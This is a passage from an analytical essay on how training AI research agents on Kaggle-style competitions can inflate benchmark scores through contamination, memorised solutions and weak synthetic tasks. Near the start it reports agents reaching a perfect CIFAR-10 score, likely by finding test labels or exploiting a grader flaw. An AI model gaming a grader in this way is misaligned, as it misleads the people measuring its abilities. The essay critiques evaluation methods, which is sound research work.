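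Some MLGym scores are also implausibly high. The reported averages imply that the trained 8B and 14B models each got exactly 100% on CIFAR-10 in two of three runs. Even excellent image classifiers make some mistakes on this dataset, so the agents probably found the test labels or a flaw in the grader. If GPT-5 took similar shortcuts, a filter based on the score would have kept those runs.

In a third test, the agents had to find better settings for training a small language model. The trained agents improved the result by about 5% on their first attempt, which Cai and colleagues describe as creative reasoning. But the agents had not yet seen the result of any experiment of their own, so the improvement must come from reading the code and applying what the model already knew. This could well be general skill, but it isn't evidence that the agents learned to do research by experiment.

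### Separating training and test competitions

Developers can also train on real competitions and test on different ones. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) took the 20 MLE-Dojo competitions with the smallest datasets in each of three categories (tables, text and images). In each category, they used the 15 smallest for training and held out the other five. They dropped one held-out competition because its grader didn't work, which left 45 for training and 14 for testing. They fixed this rule before training, so they couldn't choose a split that made the results look good.

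One paper cites contamination as a reason for using MLE-Dojo instead of MLE-bench, since many winning solutions to MLE-bench's competitions were published before current models' training data was collected. But it also describes MLE-Dojo as a superset of MLE-bench's competitions. The held-out competitions include Quora's contest on duplicate questions and a contest on cassava leaf diseases, both old and well documented. The split keeps the test competitions out of reinforcement learning, but the model may already have read their solutions in pretraining. The agent also receives each competition's real name, which makes recall easier.

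Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the training set includes Jigsaw's first contest on toxic comments, while the test set includes its later contest on toxicity and identity bias. The two use different data and metrics, but good methods for the first are likely to help with the second. The training set also contains the insults competition, another contest on abusive comments. Excluding all related tasks would be too strict for measuring general skill, and even Jin and colleagues' rule for outside advice allows earlier editions. But only four text competitions are held out, so it would be worth reporting the average without the later Jigsaw contest.

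On the held-out competitions, the 9B model beat an average of 9.6% of human competitors before training and 21.6% afterwards. On 60 tasks from DSBench, another benchmark built from Kaggle competitions, its score rose from 23.9% to 32.8%. Yang and colleagues found no matching names between these tasks and the training set, so the agent can't have gained by memorising the test competitions during reinforcement learning.

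The agent could still have learned to rely more on what it remembered from pretraining. In the invented example, an agent that switches entirely to recall improves from 40% to 60% on any set of public tasks, including ones held out of training. Held-out tasks can reveal this switch only if they are also newer than the model.

The way Yang and colleagues calculate the reward could add to the problem. To save time, they run the agent's programs for only about 10% of the groups of attempts. For the rest, an untrained copy of the same model predicts from the code how well each program would do. This reduced computation by a factor of three to four. But if the copy remembers which methods won a competition, it may give high scores to programs that resemble them, whether or not they work. Training the 9B model on predicted scores alone worked less well than training it on real execution (16.1%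 compared with 18.8%). The full method uses real results to correct the predictions, but nobody has tested whether the errors favour remembered solutions.

### Agent runs as training data

Training a model to imitate runs on real competitions carries a more direct risk, because the training data can contain complete solutions to the test tasks. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes Agents-A1, a 35-billion-parameter model from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that learned partly from such runs. The team took competitions from MLE-Dojo and added other finished Kaggle competitions, using their software to make new test sets and graders for the added ones.

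A stronger model then attempted each competition several times, using a scaffold that records every program, error message and score in a tree. The team graded the runs again, kept those that ended in a valid and competitive submission, and cut out stretches where the agent regressed. They then trained Agents-A1 to predict what the stronger model wrote at each step. These runs were part of a set of about 100,000 across many subjects, averaging 45,000 tokens each.

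On the 22 low-complexity competitions in MLE-bench, the medal rate rose from 24.2% for the original model to 39.4% after imitation and 43.9% after a further stage of training. With three runs per competition, the number of medals rose from 16 to 29.

The Agents-A1 paper describes removing duplicate runs but doesn't mention removing the test competitions from the training data. The overlap between the two could be large. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) lists results for the same 22 competitions, and at least nine of them, including the insults and cactus photograph competitions, also appear in Yang and colleagues' training set, which comes from MLE-Dojo. The Agents-A1 team may have left these out, but without a list of the training competitions, readers can't tell how much of the gain comes from having seen solutions.

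A new test set protects against remembered answers, but not against a remembered strategy or most of the code, which would work equally well on both the old and new test sets. A recorded run is also more useful to a model than a winner's post, because it contains working code and shows how to fix errors along the way.

The paper's showcase example has the same problem. In a 12-hour run on a contest to detect whale calls, Agents-A1 raised its validation AUC from 0.58 to 0.9935 and reached gold-medal level. It also found that the training and test recordings came from different times and adapted its method. But the contest dates from 2013 and is one of the 22 test competitions, so the result is less impressive than it would be on a new problem.

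Training of this kind can also teach an agent the format of the benchmark. *K2-Horizon* (2026) turns Kaggle datasets into training tasks whose files, submission format and tools match those of its evaluation. An agent trained on these tasks should make fewer mistakes with files and submissions, which would raise its medal rate even if it had learned nothing about machine learning.

### What synthetic tasks give up

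Synthetic tasks avoid most of these leaks, but they can be poor practice for real research. The road-damage task has 147 images. If the test set was made about a fifth the size of the training set, as instructed, the grader used only about 25 of them. A single image then changes accuracy by 4 percentage points, so luck can decide whether an attempt earns a medal. An agent that trains on such small datasets also gets little practice at handling large ones, which is a big part of many Kaggle competitions.

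The baselines may be weak too. Zhou and colleagues' check requires the gold threshold to beat a file of placeholder predictions, but it doesn't require this of the lower thresholds, so a bronze medal could be worth no more than a random guess on some tasks. The agent also earns 40% of the maximum reward for correct formatting and a valid submission, so much of the training rewards basic competence. Rewarding these basics helps weak models learn, and the 30B model won only half as many medals when the reward depended on format and gold alone.

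*RSI-Forge* (2026) tries to set a higher bar by building tasks from research papers. A separate agent reads each paper and implements its method, and the result becomes the baseline. The four models tested beat this baseline in 68 of 120 tasks. These wins mean less if the separate agent reproduced the method poorly. On NatureBench, agents that had the full paper usually still fell short of its result, so a reproduced baseline may often be easier to beat than the published one.

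Building tasks from papers also lets the model rely on memory, since it may know the paper or later work that improves on it. *Fisher-R1* (2026) avoids this by training agents for statistical testing on 8,642 simulated tasks. Software generates both the data and the correct answer for these tasks, so no task from the project's benchmark can enter the training set.

Tasks with different stories can still pose the same problem, however. *Fisher-R1* uses several stories for the same underlying data generator, and the synthetic sandbox's 912 tasks came from only 60 competitions, about 15 from each. An agent could learn to recognise the patterns these tasks share, or the kinds of hidden rule that language models tend to write. Zhou and colleagues' validation scores rose during training, but unless they held out whole source competitions, most of the validation tasks closely resembled tasks in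 the training set.

It's also unclear how much this training helps the strongest agents. The models in the sandbox experiment won three to seven medals in 22 competitions after training, and many of their gains came from fixing basic errors that better models rarely make.

A direct test would be to train two copies of a strong model by reinforcement learning, one on real competitions and the other on synthetic versions of them, and then give both copies old competitions and ones newer than the model. If training on real competitions mainly strengthens recall, the first copy should beat the second by more on the old competitions than on the new ones, where it might even do worse. Zhou and colleagues already have 60 competitions with synthetic counterparts. The main obstacle is that programs take more than 13 times as long to run on the originals.
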